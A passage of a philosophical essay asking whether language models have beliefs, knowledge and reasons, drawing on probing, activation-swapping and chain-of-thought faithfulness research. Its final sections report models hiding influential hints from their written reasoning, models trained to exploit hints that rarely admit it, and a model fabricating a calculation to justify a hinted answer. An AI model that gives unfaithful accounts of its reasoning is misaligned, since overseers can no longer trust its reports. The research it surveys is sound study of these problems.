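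Even if Budding is right, tacit knowledge isn't the knowledge that the reasons-knowledge thesis requires. After a successful edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-J meets Davies's constraints just as well as before, so it would tacitly "know" that the tower is in Rome. But that is false, and nobody can know something false. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Tacit knowledge seems closer to belief, or to one of the things that belief requires.

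### How stable are a model's beliefs?

In 2026 several groups measured how stable models' answers are. The mildest test is to reword a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of 405 questions correctly in the original wording and 73.7% after a paraphrase. Across eleven set-ups covering nine models, the share of correct answers never changed by more than 2.6 percentage points. But these totals don't measure how many individual answers changed. A model that lost twenty correct answers and gained twenty others would have the same score, despite changing its answer to forty questions.

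Pressure has a larger effect. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge model compared Qwen 3 32B's baseline answers with its answers under a first layer of attack. By its ratings, Qwen capitulated at least partly in 68.2% of cases but fully in only 11.0%. Models were also only moderately consistent in whether they held firm across three phrasings of the same item.

Such results are hard to interpret because someone who gives way under pressure may have changed their mind or may just want the argument to end. *Who Flips?* (2026) separates these possibilities by showing seven frontier models a coherent argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, with no user disagreeing with them. Even then, the models did not reliably keep their correct answers. Changing one's mind in response to an argument is at least something believers do, although a bad argument should not persuade them.

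Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used models' internal states to measure how stable their beliefs are. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris. The researchers trained a probe to classify statements as believed, disbelieved or neither. For each believed statement P, they took every other statement x that the model didn't disbelieve, gave the model the sentence "Given x, P", and used a probe to measure its support for the whole sentence. The stability of P is the share of these cases in which support stays above a threshold, which is set by the least-supported statement still classified as believed.

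They measured 12 open models, released between February 2024 and March 2025, on three kinds of statement. For a typical model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. The strength of a belief on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, and the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models. The absolute scores depend heavily on the method, and a second way of estimating conditional support moved them closer to 1.

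Dies and colleagues then checked whether the stability of a belief inside a model predicts what the model does. They paired statements that a model believed equally strongly but with different stability, and challenged the model on each one three times, as a disagreeing user might. Support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The pattern was consistent but weak. The typical difference was one to three percentage points of probability, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so it would include a belief that grew stronger when challenged.

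A model can change its answer without changing its belief. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false, largely because the models checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. For "believe" and three similar verbs, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when the prompt included an instruction not to check whether the claim was true. These prompts concern the user's beliefs, not the model's, but the results show that wording can change which question a model answers while its view of the facts stays the same.

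*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by asking whether a single underlying set of beliefs would predict a model's various outputs. Describing early models this way was not always useful, but highly capable models are coherent enough that it predicts their behaviour well. The paper accepts that a sceptic can agree with this and still deny that the models have beliefs. Interpretationists can't deny it, because they hold that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way. For the purpose of acting on a reason, capable models seem to have states enough like beliefs to make it worth asking whether any of them are knowledge.

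### What would make the belief knowledge?

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it places an obscure museum in Turin, a city the engineer picked at random. By luck, the museum is in Turin. The model answers every question about the museum's location correctly, however the question is worded, and uses the location to plan a tourist's route. The model's internal state could be accurate, coherent and in use. But the model doesn't know where the museum is, just as Edmund, the skater with the careless friend, didn't know that the ice was thin. To count as knowledge, a true belief must also come about in a reliable way, and the route from the fact to the belief must explain why the belief is right.

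Facts that a model learns in training can meet these conditions. If France had a different capital, people would have written different things about it, and a model trained on their text would have learned a different answer. The model learns the fact indirectly, just as most people learn the capitals of countries they have never visited. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this *derivative answerability*. People who write about the world check and correct one another, and what a model learns from their text reflects some of those corrections.

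This route is limited because it closes when training ends. If a country moves its capital afterwards, the change can't affect a model that works from memory alone. Reynolds contrasts this with *live answerability*, where a new discrepancy between the output and the world can still affect what the system produces. A model has this only as part of a larger arrangement of records, tools and checks. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model trained on laboratory reports containing many such numbers. But the instrument's error is likely to be discovered, while there may be nothing to reveal the model's.

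The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that we have a belief only if we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this means that language models, whose weights are fixed after training, can't have beliefs. They reply that a model can still take in new evidence from its prompt. At worst, the facts stored in its weights would not be beliefs, but the states they give rise to during a conversation could be. This reply seems reasonable, and it suggests that a fact the model has just read in a document may be a better candidate for knowledge than one it memorised.

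However, a document that a model reads may be false or out of date, and even when the document is right, the model may not use it. Memory is more reliable for some facts. For example, a model that has seen thousands of correct statements about the capital of France should not disregard them because one web page is wrong.

Some facts can't be in a model's memory. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. If the package arrives on Tuesday, the model was lucky. Having a second model check the sentence wouldn't help unless that model had access to the tracking data. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues more generally that even an ideal language model produces propositions, not observations, so better generation adds no warrant if the system has observed nothing new. This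 is right about the package, but it doesn't show that a model can't know anything from training, because the training text includes reports of what people observed.

### The failed backup

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to look after its databases. Tonight the agent is due to move the customer database to a new server, which could destroy the data if something goes wrong. Before starting, the agent finds the line "backup failed" in the backup log and postpones the move. Suppose that it has whatever a belief requires, and that it would have gone ahead if the line had been "backup completed". There are three versions of the story.

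- *The current log.* Last night's backup failed, the backup program recorded this, and the agent read the record.
- *The old log.* Because of a wrong setting, the agent opened a log from last month, when a backup also failed. Last night's backup did fail, but nothing in the file came from last night.
- *The wrong log.* Last night's backup succeeded, but a fault in the program made it record a failure.

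To keep the comparison clean, suppose also that the logs carry no dates, so that the agent gets exactly the same text each time.

According to psychologism, the agent has the same reason in all three versions, namely its belief that the backup failed, together with whatever plays the part of wanting to keep the data safe. This fits the fact that the agent does the same thing each time and would give the same explanation. But the company would care that the agent was right by luck when it read the old log, and psychologism leaves this out.

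According to the reasons-knowledge thesis, the agent with the current log can have postponed the migration because the backup failed, provided that reading the log gave it knowledge of the failure. With the old log, the backup did fail, but the agent didn't know that, so the failure wasn't its reason for postponing. With the wrong log, there was no failure to know about. In both the old-log and wrong-log cases, the agent may still have acted on the premise that the backup had failed.

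The disjunctive view groups the versions in the same way but adds that their explanations differ in kind. With the current log, the agent postponed because it knew that the backup had failed, and so because the backup had failed. With the old log or the wrong one, it postponed only because it believed that the backup had failed.

A language model makes this difference in kind harder to accept. Philosophers can only imagine a Sam or a Maja who is in the same state whether or not the belief is true, but an engineer can run the agent three times. With the same weights, text and random draws, every step of the computation will be the same. A disjunctivist could reply, as McDowell does about perception, that identical internal states don't settle what explains the agent's action, since a full explanation may include the backup itself. That is true, but the weaker common kind view already allows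 it, and nothing in the three runs suggests that knowledge affects the agent in a way that a false belief would not.

### Telling the three versions apart

So no experiment on the model alone can distinguish the three versions. If researchers changed "failed" to "completed" in the log, or altered the internal activity that represents the failure, they would get the same result in all three.

We have to experiment on the backup instead. Suppose the engineers repeat the night with the same setup, except that the backup works. The program records a success in the current log, so an agent reading that log goes ahead with the migration. An agent reading the old log still finds last month's failure and postpones. This tests whether the agent's action follows the fact, and with the old log the action doesn't, just as Edmund's didn't.

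The wrong log needs a different check, because the backup has already succeeded. The engineers can try to restore the data from last night's backup, and if this works, the log was false. They can then make a backup fail on purpose and compare the two nights. If the program records a failure on both, the agent's decision doesn't depend on whether the backup succeeded. But if the fault was a single glitch, the agent's decisions will depend on whether the backup succeeded on all other nights.

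Engineers can also test the agent by giving it the same log line with a date from last month. A careful agent would look for a newer log. If the agent ignores the date and postpones the migration anyway, it may not know that the backup failed even when the log is current, because it would treat any old log the same way. It is in much the same position as the driver who looks at a real barn in a countryside full of fakes. The agent probably does know if old logs almost never turn up where it looks, but many philosophers would say that it doesn't if the server is full of them.

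So the same model could know that a backup failed in one company and not know it in another, depending on how well each company keeps its records. People's knowledge can also depend on their surroundings. Someone who never checks whether a clock has stopped can learn the time in a house where the clocks all work. This dependence also fits Reynolds's view that the ability to correct errors belongs to the whole arrangement and not to the model alone.

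### Does only the user know?

A critic may object that the agent doesn't know anything, even when it reads the current log. On this view, the log and the model pass on information, and only the person who built or uses the system knows anything.

In the example, however, neither the designers nor the engineer in charge knows that the backup failed. The designers finished their work months ago, and the engineer is asleep. The engineer could read the log in the morning, but by then the agent will have postponed the migration. If anyone knows about the failure when the agent makes its decision, it is the agent. The critic would do better to say that nobody knows, just as nobody knows that a fox has crossed a field until someone sees the tracks.

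A smoke alarm is a better comparison than snow, because snow does nothing with the tracks in it. The alarm responds reliably to smoke, but few people would say it knows there is a fire. The agent can do more with its information than the alarm can. It may be able to run the backup again, warn the engineer, answer a question about what went wrong, and go ahead after all if it learns that the database is only a test copy. An alarm can't disregard smoke because someone is making toast. An agent with these abilities would be more like a night watchman than an alarm, and having them is much of what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use.

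*The Polite Liar* takes the middle position that language models have no beliefs but do have "knowledge-like functional states", and that we can judge whether their outputs are warranted without assuming they have minds. Judging warrant is enough to explain what is wrong with relying on an old log. But if knowledge requires belief and the agent has no beliefs, the reasons-knowledge thesis implies that it never acts because of a fact, and we would need another way to describe how it uses the current log.

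Another version of the objection is that all the agent's information comes from people, who wrote the backup program and the model's training text. This is weak, because most of what anyone knows comes from other people or from instruments they made. A reader who learns the date of a battle from a history book knows the date, even though the historian knew it first. A more serious objection is that the agent lacks something the reader has, such as consciousness or an understanding of what a backup is. But that is an objection to the claim that the agent believes anything, and it would apply equally if the log were wrong.

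## Do models use the information they contain?

An AI agent that manages a company's databases reads "backup failed" in the current log and moves the customer database anyway. It had a good reason to wait but didn't act on it. The network may have lost the information about the failure before it reached the later layers. Or the later layers may have carried that information, but it didn't affect the command the model wrote. The command is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which happened.

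### What a probe can show

To build a probe for this case, researchers would run the model on, say, a thousand logs, half of which record a failed backup. Each time, they would copy the list of numbers that one layer produces at the end of the log. Call this list h. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the backup failed:

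p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p is high for the failed backups and low for the others. The researchers then test the probe on new logs. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a probe has no access to the text that the model read. If the probe does well, h must contain information that distinguishes the failed backups from the successful ones.

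But the model might not use that information. The weights in w belong to the probe, and the model's later layers may use h differently or may not use this part of it at all. Similarly, a forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use the rings to track its age. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

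### Changing the model from the inside

To test for use, researchers change the information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes too. One method is to erase it. The probe's weights define a direction among all the possible values of h, and researchers can subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w

Since w·h′ is zero, the probe now gives the same reading for every log. If the agent used to wait after a failed backup and now goes ahead, the erased information was probably contributing to its decision. If the agent still waits, it may not have been using the information, or it may have had a second copy elsewhere. If it starts writing nonsense, the researchers have damaged something else.

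Swapping avoids some of this damage because the inserted numbers come from a real run, so they are less likely to produce nonsense. Researchers run the model on two logs that are identical except that one says "backup failed" and the other says "backup completed". They then copy h from the "backup completed" run into the "backup failed" run and let that run continue. If the agent now moves the database, the difference between the two logs must have been affecting its decision through h. Swapping also shows more than erasure does, since it tests whether the agent does what the new information supports, not just whether it stops doing what it did before.

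A third method is to edit a fact stored in the model's weights, which affects every later conversation. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this by changing where a model located the Eiffel Tower. Budding describes a version of the experiment in which the edit places the tower in Berlin, and the model then writes that people pass the Brandenburg Gate as they walk to it. This is better evidence that the model uses the edited fact than if it only named Berlin when asked where the tower is, because giving directions is a different task from naming a city. But an edit shows only that the altered weights *can* control the answer, not that they produced the original one.

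Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried a similar test on truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, they asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, changed the activity that seemed to mark it as true, and checked whether the model became less likely to answer "True". A positive result would show that the model uses this activity to answer questions about truth, but the model might not use it in other tasks, such as planning a trip to Paris.

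### Right answers that models don't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models contain but don't express. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with seven to nine billion weights each, asking who someone had married, which company made a product, which label an artist recorded for or who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another model to mark them right or wrong. If the correct answer from their dataset wasn't among the samples, they added it.

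They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing that answer. The internal score came from a linear probe they had trained on other questions to judge from the model's internal activity whether a candidate was right. For each method, they measured the model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Random scoring would give a share of about half.

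One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2, a model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The researchers accepted both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" and paired each with the four wrong candidates, making eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

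The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

This is strong evidence that the models contained information they didn't write, but it doesn't show that they represented the right answer while answering and failed to use it. The probe read the model's activity after the researchers had supplied "Volvo Buses" as a candidate. When the model answers without being given a candidate, it may have no internal state that represents Volvo Buses as the maker. Similarly, a person may be unable to recall an actor's name but recognise it at once when they hear it. The model could also use some of this information. When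 the researchers asked it whether a candidate was correct, its probability of answering "True" was a better guide to the candidate's correctness than its probability of writing the candidate.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier used a probe to choose among 30 answers that a model gave to the same question. When asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. The probe picked Blaenavon. On trivia questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once, choosing by probe raised accuracy from 11% to 53%. On arithmetic problems with the same pattern of answers, it raised accuracy from 10% to 82%. Over all the trivia questions, accuracy rose less, from 63% to 71%.

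The information that "Caerleon" was wrong may have been available to the model only after it wrote that answer, since the signal was strongest at the answer itself. Activity at a later token can't change an earlier one, so this signal came too late to prevent the mistake, although a model that kept writing could use it to correct itself. A signal present before the answer began seemed to reflect how likely the model was to get the question right, not which answer was right.

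*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested where these signals come from in 12 models by blocking the flow of information from the key words of the question and checking whether the probe's output changed. In some cases the signal depended on the question, while in others it came from the written answer alone. The second kind of signal might arise because the answer looks like a guess, not because it conflicts with a fact the model has. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task rarely outperformed the model's output probabilities on an unrelated task. So there may be no general record of what is true for these models to use.

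### Working out the right move and making another

A model can work out what to do, write it down and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a game in which a player presses one of several buttons on each of 50 turns. Each button pays out random amounts around its own hidden average. The player has to decide whether to keep pressing the button that has paid best so far or try others that might be better.

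A standard strategy, called upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The player presses any untried buttons first, then the button with the highest score. In 64 games, the researchers asked Gemma 2 27B to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

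When the model had to try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the strategy itself, so it could make good use of what it knew about the buttons once it had tried them all. Its main problem seems to have been a strong tendency to press whichever button had already given good results, which its own calculation was too weak to overcome. Training with rewards reduced this tendency in smaller versions of Gemma 2.

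*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model's reasoning was correct, it chose the right option 41.6% of the time, and a version trained as a research agent did so 50.3% of the time. Picking at random would have given 33%, so the original model's reasoning had little effect on its choices.

The gap can be much smaller in larger models that reason before they act. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that require an external tool, such as a search engine. Sometimes models correctly judged that they needed the tool but didn't call it, and sometimes they wrongly judged that they didn't need it but called it anyway. The first mistake was more common than the second by 42.58 percentage points in an instruction-following version of Qwen3 235B, but by only 1.96 points in the version that reasons first. The two versions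 also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error across a whole benchmark for every strong system, including a reasoning model. The causes included irrelevant cues and failures to combine facts. In simulated household tasks, one fast model read the state of the home almost perfectly, but telling it what to aim for next raised its score by 16 points, an improvement that no number of extra facts could produce. The model had the facts but lacked a plan that would make them relevant, so it wasn't ignoring a reason it had.

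*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes read inside gpt-oss-20b with what the model did. The model had to move around a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the model began reasoning, probes could tell with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

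The researchers also tried to measure the gap across 3,194 decisions. They estimated from the model's moves how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given the position that the probes read. The average loss fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it reasoned. Yet the probes identified the model's exact location less often after reasoning, in 13.1% of cases instead of 34.8%. So the model's moves seem to have improved without a sharper representation of where it was.

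These figures depend on estimates of what the model valued, and those estimates were poor. They predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. A random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Much of the measured gap before reasoning could therefore come from bad estimates. The three cases in which the model walked into a wall are better evidence that it had a ground it didn't use, but three examples are too few to establish how common the problem is.

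### Questions asked backwards

Models sometimes fail to answer a question because it doesn't match the form in which they learned the fact. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the best-known example, the *reversal curse*. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer a question that gave them B and asked for A. For instance, a model might name the club where Oasis played their first gig but not the band that played its first gig at that club. Models therefore seemed to learn facts in only one direction.

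In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that all but one of the 13 models they tested still did worse on reverse questions, but they argue against this explanation. They asked ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as *known* if the model usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it, two in each direction. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the gap shrank to two percentage points.

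The models could also recognise reverse answers that they couldn't produce. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. A model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others, but that should help equally in both directions. The models apparently contain the link from the club to the band, but it is harder for them to use when the prompt doesn't include the band's name.

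The same was true of facts in general. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of them but couldn't recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

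### Two steps to Austin

Other questions require a model to combine two facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Ofir Press and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often answered both parts of such a question correctly but got the full question wrong. Larger models had the same problem, because they improved faster on the parts than on the full questions.

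For more recent models, finding the facts may be as much of an obstacle as combining them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped just as much with simple questions as with complex ones, though it should have helped more with complex ones if combining facts were the main difficulty. The comparison is rough, because only about a tenth of the questions had more than one step.

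In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found direct evidence that a model can use an intermediate fact. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing any reasoning. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable topic. Features for Texas became active between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin", although the word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

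Replacing the model's representation of Texas showed that the answer depended on it, whereas a probe could only have detected the representation. The researchers also found a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin, so erasing the representation might have left the answer unchanged and given the false impression that the model wasn't using it.

So far, the evidence that models use their internal states seems clearer for answers to questions than for an agent's actions. Okcu and colleagues tried to change gpt-oss-20b's moves on a grid by editing its internal activity while it reasoned, but the edits had limited effect. When they instead inserted part of the written reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the inserted text. The limited effect of the edits doesn't show that the model ignores its internal representations of the grid, because it may represent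 the same information in several places and the edits may have missed the one it used.

### What does it mean that a model "cannot" use a fact?

No experiment has shown the strongest claim, that a model contains a fact it could never use. The 1,000 attempts in *Inside-Out* used only one wording of each question, and a different prompt might have produced the right answer. After reading the right passage, GPT-5 could supply most of the facts that it had failed to recall even with reasoning.

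A weaker claim is that a model can't use a fact for a particular task. Many of the results support this. A model may recognise a band in a list but be unable to name it, or report that there is a wall ahead and still walk into it. Lois had the same sort of limitation. She could tell a waiter that her fish contained salmonella but couldn't use this in deciding whether to eat it. However, Lois lacked the information that salmonella is dangerous, whereas the model that walked into a wall presumably had the information that walls block movement.

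In other cases the model can use the fact but needs to reason first. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if the models had just been guessing or inferring the answers from general knowledge, so reasoning seems mainly to have helped them recall facts they had already encoded.

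Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, whatever the reasoning contains. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Recalling related facts helped more than filler did. For example, the model misnamed the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but named him correctly when given the facts it had recalled about earlier kings, with the answer removed. Recalling false facts can also lead the model to wrong answers. On one set of questions, it was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact it recalled was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false.

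Models don't always make the best use of their reasoning time when recalling what they know. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, and that further training improved their recall.

A model may have learned a fact but need time to retrieve it. If its reasoning is switched off, it has to answer without that time and may fail to use the fact. Whether a model can act on a fact may therefore depend on a setting that a company chose to save money, as well as on what the model has learned.

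### A reason or only a cause?

If changing a piece of information inside a model changes what the model does, the information can cause the behaviour. That isn't enough to make it the model's reason. In Hornsby's example, a man's belief makes him blush, but it isn't his reason for blushing.

Suppose that the database agent waits when it reads "backup failed", and that swapping in the state from a successful backup makes it go ahead. It might be treating the failure as a reason to wait, or it might have learned that "failed" usually comes before "postpone" and would postpone any task after any failure. Researchers could test this by making the failure a reason to hurry. For example, they could tell the agent that the backup failed because the old server's disk is dying, and that the database will be lost unless it is moved tonight. An agent that still waits is ignoring what the failure implies,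 just as Geri cuts the blue wire no matter what cutting it would do.

The Dallas experiment partly passes this kind of test. Replacing Texas with California produced the answer that would be right if Dallas were in California, rather than just disrupting the answer. So, unlike the blushing man's belief, the intermediate state had an effect that matched what it supported.

The case that a model acts for reasons would be more convincing if the same features led to different answers when the question changed. For example, the fact that Dallas is in Texas supports answering "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and "Houston" when they ask for its largest city. A model that used its Texas features to reach both answers would have more than a fixed link from a state to its capital. If it also used them to plan a route or work out a sales tax, it would be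 hard to deny that the features guide its answers because the information they carry supports those answers.

This would fit Baum and colleagues' functional account of reasons, but it wouldn't satisfy Graff, because swapping one state for another can't show whether a model has a perspective of its own. Such experiments can still rule out a particular reason for what a model did. If the agent would have waited whatever the log contained, and no other consideration would have replaced the failed backup as its reason, then the failed backup isn't why it waited.

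## Does the reasoning a model writes out produce its answer?

Suppose the database agent reads "backup failed", writes that moving the database now could destroy the only good copy, and postpones the move. The reason it wrote may not be what made it wait, because people often write sentences like this, and a model trained on their text might produce one whatever the actual cause.

A model's written reasoning can mislead by omitting something that influenced its answer or by citing something that didn't. Jones, the coach who sends his daughter onto the field because he wants her to score, does both if he tells a parent he did it because it was her turn. He omits his real reason and cites one that didn't influence him. A coach who acts for both reasons but mentions only the player's turn tells the parent something true but still omits one of his reasons.

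Jones talks to the parent after he has acted, but a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the text might help produce the answer as well as describe where it came from. A shopkeeper who adds up a long bill on paper needs the written figures to reach the total, even if she never writes down why she gave a discount. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean both how accurately the text describes the way the model reached its answer and how much the model used the text to reach it, and most of their tests measure only one of these.

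### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influence their answers. They put multiple-choice examples in the prompt and arranged the options so that the right one was always in the same place, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order of the options. When the order pushed a model towards a wrong answer, the model still wrote a detailed argument for that answer.

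In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer that seemed to have leaked. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models that were rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

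Reasoning models still mention hints more often than ordinary models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's two scores, 39% and 59%, suggest that the rate depends heavily on which hints researchers choose.

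Young repeated Chen's test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions, six types of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The reasoning acknowledged hints that cited a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints that the model had given a certain answer before only 35.5% of the time.

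Small differences between such figures mean little, because it is often unclear whether a passage acknowledges a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a professor's opinion, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. But the choice of classifier alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 40% and 90%.

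Models may also discuss a hint in the chain of thought and then leave it out of the visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that a hint pointed to, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the chain of thought, and in 0.5% only in the answer. These figures are rough, because the search words included "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily come up for other reasons, and some models might have chosen the same wrong option without the hint. An answer is also usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so it has to leave most things out. Still, someone who reads only the answers will miss much of what influenced them.

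### Is an unmentioned hint a reason?

A model that uses a hint without mentioning it may still have acted for a reason. If a professor thinks the answer is C, that is some evidence for C, and a student who relies on it has a reason for choosing C whether or not she writes it down. The hint may have been the model's reason too, in which case the only fault is that its written reasoning leaves the hint out.

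The position of the options is a harder case. A student who notices that the answer is always B might treat this as evidence, while another might start to favor B without noticing the pattern. The pattern influences the second student's choice, but it isn't her reason for it.

Changing what a hint supports can help show whether a model weighs the hint as evidence or is just drawn towards whatever the prompt suggests. On a question with two options, the opinion of someone who is always wrong is as useful as that of someone who is always right, because it points to the other option. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried hints from reliably wrong sources and found that models did not treat them as strong evidence against the suggested answer. This is some reason to doubt that models weigh hints as evidence, but it is far from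 decisive, because the models may not have accepted that the sources were so unreliable.

A hint can also affect a model's answer through its reasoning. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for C, and the arguments it finds then lead it to answer C. Similarly, a man who badly wants to buy a car may look only for points in its favour, find some good ones and buy it because of them. His wish explains why he thought of those points, but they may still be reasons for which he bought the car. Likewise, the hint would be an explanatory reason for the model's answer, and the arguments might be the model's motivating reasons.

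Sometimes a model works backwards from its answer to the reasoning it writes out. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. When the researchers traced its internal activity, they found that it had chosen 0.8 because that would give 4. The student with the pendulum did base her belief about its period on its length, but the model only presented 0.8 as the basis for its answer. Its written reasoning fabricated a basis for the answer as well as leaving out the hint's influence.

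### Cutting off and corrupting the reasoning

Planting a hint doesn't show whether a model uses the text it writes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changed too. The study used a model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

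In one test, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences had probably made no difference to the answer.

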